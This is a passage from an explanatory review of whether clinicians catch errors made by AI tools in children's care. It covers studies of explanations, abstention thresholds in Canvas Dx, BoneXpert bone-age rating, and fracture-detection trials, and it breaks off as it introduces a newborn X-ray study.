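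Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care clinicians in Australia, four of whom worked with children and one with newborns. The clinicians saw explanations from two methods for each of two patients whose deterioration a tool had correctly predicted. For one patient, one method's main reason matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but none of the other method's reasons did. For the other patient, both methods identified the sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

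The clinicians were mostly untroubled by these conflicts as long as the prediction was accurate. This makes sense if they treat an alert as a reason to examine the patient, but it is less reassuring if a hospital expects them to use explanations to audit the software. The neonatal doctor preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". A doctor who judges explanations this way will catch a strange reason, but may accept a wrong result if the reason given for it is familiar. Rahman and colleagues showed the clinicians no wrong alerts, so their study does not measure how often that happens.

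Brown and colleagues compared three types of explanation in a preprint about adult patients. They showed 39 nurses and doctors five cases that the model had rated as high risk, with three explanations of each. The first gave each input's contribution, much as Shapley values do. The second showed what would have to change for the risk to fall below the threshold, and the third stated a rule that was enough to produce the result. Clinicians reported more trust and better understanding with all three types, and contributions had the strongest effects. Nearly half preferred to see several types together. But an expert had checked that all five patients appeared to be at high risk, so extra trust was appropriate in every case, whereas it would do harm if the tool were wrong.

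### An experiment with deliberately biased models

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested what happens when the tool is wrong. They gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases, with chest X-rays, of adults with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was the cause. *The Hospitalist* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

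Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced each prediction. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
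|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. Even a gain of 7.2 points would recover less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased model. These figures measure clinicians' accuracy over three diagnoses, not the share of the tool's errors they corrected.

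The explanations contained a clue to the AI's bias because they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To catch the error, a clinician had to see the colour over the bones, realise that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, and discard the prediction. Many were not looking for this kind of fault, and Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased.

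Later research gives little reason to expect more from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another, researchers randomly assigned 118 non-experts to one of three types of explanation. Those who saw what would have to change for the AI to give a different result scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than the other two groups.

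*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) tested AI treatment advice. Intensive-care doctors assessed six simulated adults with sepsis, then saw safe or unsafe recommendations with explanations. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not spend longer on the explanations when the advice was unsafe. The doctors seem to have noticed a problem without turning to the explanations to identify it.

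The percentages from the Michigan experiment don't carry over to children. COPD is a disease of adults, and the participants judged written cases, not patients in front of them. But the experiment's biased models made errors that depended on the patient's characteristics, and a tool trained on adults could fail in infants in much the same way. The participants were also generalists, like most of the clinicians who treat children in emergency departments. A paediatric radiologist might do better, because interpreting a heat map requires knowing what an infant's chest should look like. No comparable experiment has used children's cases and deliberately biased models.

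### Whether explanation or validation should come first

Hildt describes an unresolved dispute over whether explanations are essential to safe medical AI. Many of those who doubt that they are would put the effort into validation, which means testing whether the tool works on the patients hospitals will use it for.

Supporters of explanations can point to faults that these methods have already exposed. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables, with a visit from a priest among the strong predictors. That predictor works as long as priests visit dying patients, but the model could fail in a hospital with different practices. Testing it on more patients from the same hospital would probably have missed the problem, because the same practice would have applied to them.

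Researchers found the fault involving the priest at their desks, where they had time to study the model. This supports using explanations during development, but not requiring one on every screen. A test at another hospital might also have exposed the fault. One argument against requiring explanations is that doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work, and AI should meet the same standard. Explanations can also be falsely reassuring. *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence in pediatric medicine* notes that an explanation added after the fact may not reflect the model's real decision process. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) write in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence of a dependable prediction.

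Supporters of explanations reply, with good reason, that validation only describes groups. If a tool is right for 98% of toddlers, it is wrong for the other 2%, and the nurse can't learn from a trial which toddlers those are. She found the error in the crying child's score because the screen listed heart rate as a reason for it. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because under rules on human review clinicians are expected to catch an AI tool's mistakes one patient at a time, and doctors aren't expected to do that with drugs. Some childhood diseases are also so rare that developers may never have enough patients to validate a tool separately for each age group.

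A lack of testing on infants can also be an argument against relying on explanations, because a plausible explanation may make clinicians forget that the tool is untested. In newborn care, *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* calls explainability "non-negotiable" and says its absence is why none of the 46 studies it reviewed reported a model in clinical use at scale. But the models may have stayed out of use for other reasons, including a lack of outside validation, and a developer could add an explanation to any of them without making it more accurate.

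In tests, software that analysed emergency calls identified cardiac arrests faster than human dispatchers and missed fewer of them. But in a trial in Copenhagen, dispatchers who received its alerts during live calls did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them. Hildt suggests that dispatchers may have been reluctant to rely on the alerts because they came without an explanation. Nobody studied the dispatchers' reasons, and poor training or the software's many false alarms could also account for the result. The trial shows that hospitals have to validate the tool and its users together, but it does not show that an explanation would have solved the problem.

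The case for putting validation first is stronger in children's care. A fault that comes from adult training data can affect every toddler the tool is used on, and the best experiment so far found no clear sign that explanations help clinicians recover from that kind of fault. Explanations are still useful for prompting clinicians to check the inputs, especially if the screen also shows the raw readings and when staff took them, as the Pittsburgh clinicians wanted.

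Researchers could test this division of labour by randomly assigning paediatric nurses and doctors to see the same right and wrong scores with or without explanations. The wrong scores would come from bad readings, missing results or adult training data. Comparing the two groups would show which kinds of error explanations help staff catch, and whether explanations also lead staff to dismiss true alarms.

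## How hospitals and developers build the review step

A tool that did well in testing can still cause harm if a nurse sees its score too early or has no time to question it. When developers and hospitals build the review step, they decide when the clinician sees the output, which outputs need review and who reviews them, when the tool should withhold a result, what to record, and who can switch the tool off. Most of these choices are trade-offs between preventing errors and saving staff time. Modi (2026) warns in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that AI often raises the risk of burnout when hospitals add it without redesigning the work.

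### Judging before or after the output

If a doctor examines the child and records an opinion before seeing the output, the output can't influence that opinion. This order should reduce errors of commission. It should also reduce errors of omission, because the doctor has looked at the whole X-ray whether or not the software marks anything on it. The doctor still has to assess every child fully, so the software saves little time. Some doctors will also stick to their first opinion and override a correct output.

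Showing the output first is faster, but the doctor then starts from the software's answer. Some tools have to show it first. A sepsis alert is meant to send a nurse to a child whom nobody was about to examine, so the nurse can't form an opinion beforehand. The hospital can still ask the nurse to look at the child before reading the reasons for the score.

### Which outputs trigger a review

With a lower alert threshold, the tool misses fewer sick children, but staff have more alerts to review. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 children, ten of whom are ill, and a nurse spends five minutes reviewing each child it flags. At one threshold it flags 108 children, nine of them ill, and the reviews take nine hours. At a lower threshold it flags 250, including all ten who are ill, and the reviews take almost 21 hours. Spending about twelve more hours of nursing time to find one more sick child may be justified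 for sepsis but not for a mild illness. The extra false alarms may also lead nurses to dismiss alerts, and the lower threshold would then find fewer sick children than this calculation suggests.

If nurses examine only the children the tool flags, nobody catches the ones it misses. A hospital can limit this risk by keeping its routine checks on every child, although it then saves less time than the seller may have promised.

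### Canvas Dx and the option of giving no answer

Adding a second threshold lets a tool abstain, or give no result, in doubtful cases. The tool returns "yes" if its score is above the upper threshold and "no" if it is below the lower one. Between the two, the clinician decides. This is meant to prevent confident wrong answers.

Canvas Dx, made by the US company Cognoa, works this way. It helps doctors to diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months when a parent or professional is concerned about their development. It needs three inputs:

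- A parent or other caregiver answers 18 or 21 questions on a phone, depending on the child's age, in about five minutes, and uploads two short home videos.
- A trained analyst watches the videos and answers 28 or 33 questions, in about 11 minutes.
- The doctor answers 13 or 15 questions about the child, in about ten minutes.

An algorithm built from many decision trees combines the answers and gives a positive, negative or indeterminate result. The doctor has to observe the child before seeing the result, but does not have to commit to a diagnosis. Cognoa could add a question asking for a provisional diagnosis. Answering it would take the doctor a few seconds, and the answers would later show how often the software changed the doctor's mind.

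*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports the study that supported FDA's authorisation. Some of the researchers worked for Cognoa. They enrolled 711 children at 14 sites in six US states. The pandemic disrupted the study, and 425 children completed it. Specialists diagnosed each child without knowing the software's result.

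| Canvas Dx result | Autism | Another developmental or behavioural condition | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

Only 135 children (31.8%) received a definite result. Of these results, 80.8% of the positives and 98.3% of the negatives were correct. Sensitivity among these 135 children was 98.4% and specificity was 78.9%.

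These figures reflect a deliberate choice of thresholds. Stricter thresholds make the tool's results more reliable but leave more children without a result. Cognoa and FDA agreed that more than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results had to be correct. Cognoa then tried different thresholds on its development data and compared how often the tool would abstain at each level of accuracy. FDA's *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, the decision that authorised the product, requires the labelling to explain how the company set the thresholds.

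Megerian and colleagues say that without abstention, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. This exaggerates the benefit of abstention, because it counts all 290 indeterminate results as wrong answers. If the tool had called all 290 children "not autistic", sensitivity would have been 51.6%, but specificity would have been 95%. If it had called them all autistic, specificity would have been 18.5%, but sensitivity would have been 99%. The better argument for abstention is that without it, the tool would have given many families a wrong answer, including up to 58 who would have been told that their autistic child was not autistic.

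When the software abstains, it leaves the hard cases to the doctor. Nearly half the autistic children in the study (58 of 122) got an indeterminate result. Of all the children with an indeterminate result, one in five had autism and 91% had at least one developmental or behavioural condition, so a doctor who reads "indeterminate" as "probably fine" would usually be wrong. Newer versions give the doctor more information by grading indeterminate results. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports that in the data Cognoa used to set the grades, 5% of children graded "low" had autism, compared with 25% of those graded "moderate" and 35% of those graded "high".

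Results also varied by age. The tool gave a result for 39% of children under three and 26% of older children. Among children without autism who received a result, it was correct for about 67% of the younger group and 88% of the older group. A positive result in a two-year-old therefore needs careful review, and FDA (2025) states that the product is not a stand-alone diagnostic device.

The share of children who get a definite result also depends on the clinic. It was 52.5% in a study of 80 children in primary care, 60% of whom had autism. The review *Digital Mental Health* reports 63.0% among 254 children in ordinary use. Cognoa has also changed the thresholds. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that an adjustment in 2023 gave more children a definite result without altering accuracy. In April 2025, the FDA cleared a plan that lets the company adjust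 the thresholds, retrain the model and add questions without a new submission each time. A hospital needs to know which version it is running, because the 2022 figures may no longer apply to it.

### Who reviews

A specialist should catch more errors than a generalist, especially errors that come from adult data, but families may have to wait for one. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven primary care doctors in a Missouri-based programme who had trained to diagnose autism and used Canvas Dx as an aid. Children had autism diagnosed or ruled out after an average of 39 days, while waits for a first appointment at Missouri's specialist centres were 180 to 264 days. The study had no control group, and the doctors' training may account for much of the difference.

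The doctors still had to fill in a questionnaire and diagnose the 38 children whose results from the software were indeterminate. They found autism in eight of those children. The questionnaire took about six minutes, compared with 20 for the observation test they had used before, but only three of the seven doctors agreed that the device saved time overall.

The doctors agreed with all 42 definite results, but they saw each result before they made the diagnosis, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well either the software or the review worked. Resnik and colleagues tried Canvas Dx on 28 children in a specialist clinic at Children's National Hospital in Washington. It gave 22 definite results, and the specialists disagreed with two, a false positive and a missed case of autism. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the software can make errors for a reviewer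 to catch.

### BoneXpert and the case for removing the reviewer

BoneXpert estimates bone age from a hand X-ray in less than 15 seconds, according to *Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications for pediatric musculoskeletal radiology*. The Danish company Visiana launched it in 2009 to replace the human rating altogether. It can reject an unsuitable image, which is especially important because there may be no radiologist to notice the problem.

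Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, explain when the software gives no result. It estimates a separate age for each bone and discards any bone that looks unlike those in its training data, or whose age is too far from the average for the long bones of the hand and wrist. The limit is 2.4 years for children over seven and falls steadily to 1.2 years at birth. If fewer than eight bones remain, the software gives no result. This happens with about 3% of X-rays in the researchers' own practice, because of abnormal bones or a badly placed hand.

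The rule detects bones whose estimated ages are inconsistent with each other. It would probably not detect an error that shifted all the estimates in the same direction. For example, BoneXpert takes the child's sex from the image file, and girls' bones mature earlier than boys'. If a clerk had entered the wrong sex, the estimates might all be consistent but wrong.

Thodberg and colleagues also surveyed radiologists in Europe who used BoneXpert. Two of the four researchers work for Visiana, which sells the software, the survey went only to its customers, and 97 of 282 replied, so the results probably overstate the product's benefits. Before they had BoneXpert, 86% of respondents spent more than two minutes on each bone age assessment, and afterwards 21% did. Requiring radiologists to rate the bones before seeing the output would cancel most of the time saved.

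A third of the respondents (32) said they let the software take over the rating completely, but only 17 no longer looked at the image. Sixty per cent of all respondents said they needed to check the image for signs of disease, such as abnormal bone growth or Turner syndrome (a chromosome disorder in girls), while 14% wanted to make sure that the bone age was right. Forty per cent never overrode the software, and another 43% did so in fewer than 5% of cases.

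There is a reasonable case for leaving bone age rating to the software. An error in bone age is usually less serious than a missed cancer. The hand has many bones, so the software can discard a few doubtful ones. People rate the same image differently, which makes it hard to follow a child's growth over several years, and the software removes that variation. Its typical error is 0.45 years, measured against the average rating of six people.

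The main argument for keeping a radiologist is that the X-ray may show a disease that the software doesn't look for. Thodberg and colleagues accept this and advise hormone specialists not to bypass the radiologist. Some radiologists (13%) also said the law required them to see every image.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different tasks. The software can rate the bones while a radiologist spends a few seconds looking for disease. But then the radiologist isn't really checking the bone age, so a hospital shouldn't count that glance as a safeguard against a wrong one. Thodberg and colleagues sensibly conclude that regulators should not approve an assistive tool solely on studies in which a doctor used it. Developers should also test it alone, on poor images as well as good ones, because some users will accept everything it produces.

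### What an override record can show

Recording overrides helps a hospital find errors that individual clinicians can't see. A single click takes a second but doesn't explain what was wrong. Requiring doctors to write a paragraph gives the hospital more detail, but it also gives a busy doctor a reason to accept a bad output. A short menu is a fair compromise, with choices such as "wrong input", "doesn't fit the examination" and "child too young for this tool". The software can add the child's age, the time and its own version number automatically.

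A list of overrides can't show the catch rate, because an error that everybody accepted leaves no entry. The hospital also has to check a sample of the accepted outputs. Suppose clinicians override 30 of 1,000 outputs, and later evidence shows that 20 of those overrides were right. Experts then re-examine 100 of the 970 accepted outputs and find three errors, which suggests about 29 errors among all 970. The estimates are:

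catch rate = 20 / (20 + 29) ≈ 41%

wrongful override rate = 10 / (1,000 − 49) ≈ 1%

With only three errors, the true catch rate could be much higher or lower. A random sample is also likely to miss rare disasters. To find those, the hospital could review the case of every child who came back seriously ill within a few days of a reassuring result.

Staff can follow the override rate over time to detect falling performance. If the rate among children under two rises from 3% to 9% in the month after a software update, the tool may have become less accurate for them, or a new group of more sceptical doctors may have started reviewing its output. A falling rate is also ambiguous, since the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking its output. AMIA's diagram therefore lists both user behaviour and the tool's performance as things to monitor.

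### Who can switch the tool off

Overriding a single recommendation protects only one child. If a laboratory changes its units and a sepsis tool starts to misread every lactate result, somebody has to stop the tool for the whole ward. The errors may continue for weeks if only the vendor or a committee that meets monthly can do that, but if any member of staff can, someone may switch off a useful tool after one irritating false alarm.

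A hospital could let the senior nurse or doctor on each shift suspend the tool immediately, and have a committee decide whether to restart it. The ward then needs another way to spot sick children, such as a paper chart, and staff need regular practice with it. That practice is the part of the arrangement that takes the most time, but without it, staff may be too afraid to suspend the tool.

### Silent trials and testing by age

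In a silent trial, a hospital runs a tool on its current patients but hides the output from the staff who treat them, so errors can't mislead them. Researchers later compare the output with what happened to each child. The hospital learns how many alerts to expect, whether the data arrive in time and how accurate the tool is on its patients. The trial delays any benefit, often by months. It also can't show how nurses would respond to the alerts, so the hospital still has to monitor how nurses use the tool once the alerts are visible.

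The results need to be split by age. A tool that detects sepsis in 90 of 100 children who have it may have detected 76 of the 80 who were over two (95%) but only 14 of the 20 who were younger (70%). Even good results are uncertain when the group is small. If a tool misses none of n sick children, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. A tool that detects sepsis in all 20 younger children could therefore still miss about 15% of later cases in that age group. To lower that limit to 1%, the hospital would need to test the tool on about 300 younger children with sepsis, with no missed cases.

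Local testing is useful even for an established product. BoneXpert reports bone age on a scale that researchers derived from middle-class American children between 1931 and 1942. Most of its users are in Europe, and *Comparison of bone age assessment* compares its results with manual readings in South African children. Yet only 15 of the 97 radiologists in the BoneXpert survey gave their own department's testing as a reason to trust the software.

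Some failures in children involve confidentiality rather than anatomy. In HealthTech's *AI in Pediatric Care Brings Challenges and New Efficiencies* (2025), Bimal Desai of Children's Hospital of Philadelphia describes a parent asking for a refill of a teenager's medicines. Software that drafts the reply must not mention a drug the teenager obtained at a confidential visit. Desai says tools may not work "out of the box" for children, and wants children's hospitals to take part in testing and share what they find. A developer that tested only with adult patients would have little reason to consider the teenager's case.

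### Hospital committees

Texas Children's Hospital has an AI governance and steering committee that deals with bias, regulation and invented output. According to Teresa Tonthat, the hospital's associate chief information officer, the committee also requires a "human in the middle" to verify the output of every AI model before staff make decisions about a patient. Some European departments use bone-age software without a reviewer, which this rule would not allow.

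The hospital has built its own bone-age model, trained on millions of X-rays of children's hands. Tonthat says the model improved turnaround time by 50%. The claim comes from an interview in HealthTech, a magazine linked to a technology seller, and the article gives no figures on how often radiologists correct the model. The requirement for a human reviewer is clear and easy to enforce, but the committee would need audits of accepted outputs to know whether reviewers catch any errors.

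### The burden on small hospitals

AMIA says a clinician's check of the output is not enough, both because any one encounter gives limited information and because hospitals expect clinicians, who are trained in medicine and not in computing, to understand an algorithm well enough to overrule it at the bedside. AMIA therefore wants, as a minimum, information about the training data and design, a clear statement of intended use and risks, and labels with indications and contraindications like those on drugs. It also wants clinical validation, monitoring after deployment, and explanations that are reviewed by people instead of a second AI. A hospital body with real authority over AI would supervise all this.

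Building the review step takes data analysts, paediatric specialists and time, and AMIA's draft does not explain how a hospital without spare staff or time would do it. In comments to the US health department, AMIA (2026) listed poor infrastructure, an unprepared workforce and weak governance among the barriers to responsible use of AI, and asked for funding to help with implementation.

The problem matters for children because most of their emergency visits in the United States are to hospitals that don't specialise in treating children. A general hospital that treats five infants with sepsis a year would need four years to collect the 20 cases in the example, and the developer would probably have changed the software by then. Small departments may also review less. In the BoneXpert survey, 41% of respondents at sites with fewer analyses left the rating entirely to the software, compared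 with 25% at busier sites. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Thodberg and colleagues suggest the larger hospitals may see more children with bone disease.

Small hospitals could pool their silent-trial results and override records, or rely on a children's hospital that tests tools for its region. Each hospital would still have to check that the tool receives the right inputs, since laboratories and record systems differ, but that takes much less work than a full trial. A hospital that can't do even this check could restrict the tool to adults until someone else has tested it on children with the same equipment.

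## Whether clinicians catch errors in image readings

In children's imaging, the most realistic test of whether reviewers catch AI errors is a large randomised trial of bone-age readings, run during ordinary hospital work. Studies of fractures and of newborns' abdominal X-rays are smaller or more artificial, but they show more about how readers respond when the AI is wrong.

### The bone-age trial

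To estimate bone age, a radiologist usually compares an X-ray of the child's left hand with an atlas of typical hands at each age. The result helps doctors assess growth and hormone disorders. No test gives the true bone age, so researchers have to measure accuracy against expert opinion.

David Eng of Stanford University and colleagues ran the trial at six US centres in 2018 and 2019, according to Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times*. They randomly assigned examinations to be read with or without AI, and 93 radiologists took part. In the AI group, the radiologist saw the software's estimate during normal work and could accept or change it. The radiologist's reading was final, as Stanford's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, the trial's registration, specifies.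 The reference standard was the average reading of a panel of four radiologists. Ridley (2021), in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*, gives the results:

| | Without AI (739 examinations) | With AI (792 examinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the panel | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
| More than 12 months from the panel | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| More than 24 months from the panel | 1.8% | 0.5% |
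| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds |

All four differences were statistically significant. The average error fell by little more than half a month, and David Rubin, in an editorial published with the trial, thought this was unlikely to matter clinically. The drop in large errors looks more useful. About 13 of the 739 readings without AI were off by more than two years, compared with about 4 of the 792 readings with AI.

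These averages don't show whether radiologists corrected the software's largest errors or moved towards them. The software made some large errors. In one X-ray the researchers published, it put a boy's bone age at 126 months, more than two years above the panel's 100.5. The radiologist estimated 105 months, but the boy was in the control group, so the radiologist had not seen the software's estimate. Only about four AI-assisted readings were more than two years off, so radiologists can't have accepted errors of that size very often. They may have corrected them, or the software may rarely have made them.

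One centre became less accurate with AI because its radiologists, who performed better than those at the other centres, also changed accurate AI estimates for the worse more often. Rubin concluded that individual radiologists' behaviour can cancel the benefit of the software.

### When the software is more accurate than the reviewer

*Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists' bone age assessment accuracy* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Taiwan in which six radiologists estimated bone age from 200 hand X-rays with and without AI, in sessions spread over several months. Their estimates were off by an average of 0.74 years without AI and 0.46 years with it. The AI alone was off by 0.26 years.

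All six reviewers were less accurate with the AI's help than the AI was by itself, so it seems they would have done best to accept all of its readings. The most accurate reviewer, a junior radiologist, was off by 0.30 years and disagreed with the AI on only 18 of the 200 images. The two senior radiologists disagreed with it on 65 images each and were off by 0.35 and 0.53 years.

That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison favours the AI. The two experts who set the reference answers had also labelled the Taiwanese X-rays used to train the AI, so it had learned to match their judgements in particular. A radiologist who disagreed with them for good reasons would be marked wrong.

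Chang and colleagues' data don't really support their further conclusion that automation bias affects junior radiologists more. They base it on junior radiologists accepting more of the AI's estimates, but deferring to a more accurate adviser is sensible, and the bias would show only in how readers handled wrong advice. The AI gave little wrong advice. Its average error was 0.26 years, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so it can seldom have been a whole year off. With AI assistance, 201 of the 1,200 readings were at least a year closer to the reference and 28 were at least a year further away. Most of those 28 probably came from the radiologists' own judgement or from ordinary variation between sessions.

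More than half of the disagreements (147 of 253) were about children aged eight or under. Radiologists are less confident about bone age in young children, especially those under three, so they overrode the AI most often where they had least reason to trust their own readings. They may still have been right if the AI was also less accurate at those ages, but Chang and colleagues do not report its accuracy by age.

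The same hospital has since set up a trial that should give a clearer answer. MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Bone Age Assessment* (2025), a registry entry, describes a plan for eight radiologists of differing seniority to read X-rays with both true and "fake" AI estimates. Syfrah (2025), another copy of the registry, gives February 2026 as the date for completing the main measurement. The researchers can directly measure how far a fake estimate shifts a radiologist's reading, for example if an estimate that is two years too high raises the reading by one year.

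Radiologists also underuse good advice on tasks other than assessing bone age. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with professional radiologists that was not about children. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. But a radiologist and an AI reading the same blurred X-ray may make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

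### Fracture detection in an emergency department

Reading errors are easier to study with fractures than with bone age, because the answer is usually yes or no. Fractures are harder to see in children than in adults. A growing bone has a band of cartilage near each end, called a growth plate, which appears on an X-ray as a dark line and can look like a break. In emergency departments, the first person to read the X-ray is often not a radiologist.

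*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (Ziegner, Pape and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial product, RBFracture, on 1,672 X-ray examinations of injured children aged 2 to 17 at a hospital in Leipzig. At least one fracture was present in 767 (46%). Two experienced paediatric radiologists set the reference standard, using later X-rays and surgical findings where available.

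Three residents (doctors in specialist training) read every examination. Two were in paediatric surgery and had three and six months' experience of reading children's X-rays. The third was in radiology and had two years' experience. They knew each child's history and symptoms. Each resident recorded an answer, saw the AI's result, then answered again.

| | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
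|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 83.1% | 84.9% | 92.9% | 96.3% |
| Reader 2 | 89.9% | 93.4% | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Reader 3 | 78.1% | 83.8% | 94.5% | 94.6% |
| Average | 83.7% | 87.3% | 90.7% | 92.4% |

The AI alone had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 83%. It found more fractures than the average resident but raised more false alarms. The residents and the AI together were right in about 90% of examinations, compared with roughly 87% for either alone. The surgical and radiology residents did not differ significantly, but three readers are too few to show much about the effect of experience.

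The average gain of 2.6 percentage points is the difference between corrections and new errors. After seeing the AI's result, residents changed a wrong answer to the right one in 4.1% of examinations and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.5%, or about three new errors for every eight corrections.

Ziegner and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study of another product, BoneView, in which AI raised junior radiologists' sensitivity by 10.3 points and specificity by 0.7. That study was not independent of the manufacturer, and its cases were chosen to cover particular parts of the body. The Leipzig examinations were consecutive, so the smaller gain there is probably the better guide for a hospital with similar patients and doctors. The version tested dates from 2023 or 2024, so the software may have changed since then.

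### Missed fractures and normal growth plates

The AI missed 60 of the 936 fractures. More than half of these were breaks in which a ligament tears off a small fragment of bone, or torus fractures, in which the bone buckles without breaking through. More than half of its false alarms were growth plates or other normal features of immature bone. One common site was the outer edge of the foot, where a child's fifth metatarsal has a separate piece of growing bone.

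Ziegner and colleagues do not report how the residents answered on the examinations that the AI got wrong, but their other figures limit what those answers could have been. Counted by examination, the AI missed a fracture in about 61 of the 767 children's examinations with fractures and raised a false alarm in about 154 of the 905 without, for a total of about 215 wrong results. With the AI's help, the average resident missed a fracture in about 97 of the examinations with fractures and raised a false alarm in about 69 of those without.

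The residents therefore accepted at most 69 of the AI's 154 false alarms and rejected at least 85 (55%). But they may have missed every fracture the AI missed, since they missed more than it did. At least 36 of their 97 misses were in examinations where the AI had found all the fractures.

For all errors together, the catch rate must be at least 85 out of 215. It also has an upper limit. In about 25 examinations, a resident gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's result, and if the AI was wrong each time, the resident failed to catch those 25 errors. The same reasoning gives limits for wrongful overrides among the AI's 1,457 right results:

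catch rate: between 85/215 ≈ 40% and 190/215 ≈ 88%

wrongful override rate: between 36/1,457 ≈ 2% and 141/1,457 ≈ 10%

These ranges are wide, and they are based on rounded percentages averaged over three people. The researchers could narrow them using data they already have, by counting each resident's right and wrong answers separately for the examinations the AI got right and those it got wrong.

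RBFracture also helped the residents in a way that other software may not, by putting a question mark beside low-confidence findings. The question mark appeared on 90% of its false alarms. A doctor can more easily dismiss a false finding on a growth plate when it has a question mark. When the software misses a fracture, it marks nothing, so the doctor gets no prompt to look again.

The same method gives firmer results for children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones break easily. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, AI alone was right in 74.8% of examinations, radiologists alone in 83.4% and radiologists with AI in 90.7%. The AI missed fractures in 9 of 107 examinations and raised false alarms in 18. The average radiologist with AI missed fractures in 5.3 and raised false alarms in 4.7. Radiologists must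 therefore have caught at least 63% of the AI's errors, including at least 41% of its misses and 74% of its false alarms. They wrongly overrode at most 12.5% of its correct readings.

The radiologists improved with the software's help even though it was less accurate than they were. This can happen when the two make mistakes on different X-rays and the radiologist can tell which advice to reject, as these radiologists mostly could. But the sample was small, and 61% of the examinations showed a fracture, so the result may not apply to a department where most X-rays are normal.

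A reviewer would do better with a list of where a particular tool tends to fail. The elbow is often one such place. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* tested three products on 3,013 children. Their sensitivity was 88.4% to 94.7% for the forearm and lower leg, but 72.8% to 91.6% for the elbow. In *Diagnostic value of artificial intelligence-based software*, specificity was 65% for the elbow and 91% for all upper-limb X-rays.

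RBFracture did reasonably well on the elbows in the main Leipzig group, but it found only 17 of 25 (68%) radial condyle fractures in a separate set. These elbow fractures are easy to overlook and can disturb the growth of the joint if untreated. The residents did not read this set, so it is unknown how many of the eight missed fractures they would have caught.

The list has to be specific to the product. RBFracture found all 25 fractures of the upper end of the shin bone in one set, but *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection*, a review of several products, describes a study in which AI detected only 60% of one type of growth-plate fracture at the same site. A doctor who moved to a hospital with a different product could easily rely on the wrong list.

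A doctor's doubt may also be a useful warning. The Leipzig residents had low confidence in the answers they later changed, rating it between 1.4 and 2.1 on a four-point scale. When they changed a right answer to a wrong one, two of the three became significantly less confident than before. A department could ask for a senior opinion whenever a junior doctor changes an answer because of the AI and remains unsure. Only a small share of X-rays would need this second opinion, but it would not help with a fracture that both the doctor and the AI had missed.

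### Wrong advice about newborns' X-rays

Lee and colleagues' *Expertise modulates automation bias and sentinel behavior in human-AI collaborative diagnosis* gives the most direct counts, from a simulated newborn-care task in which 14 doctors looked for free air in the abdomen on 125 X-rays. Free air usually means the bowel has a hole and the baby needs urgent surgery. The paper was still under revision at a journal in April 2026, so the figures could change.

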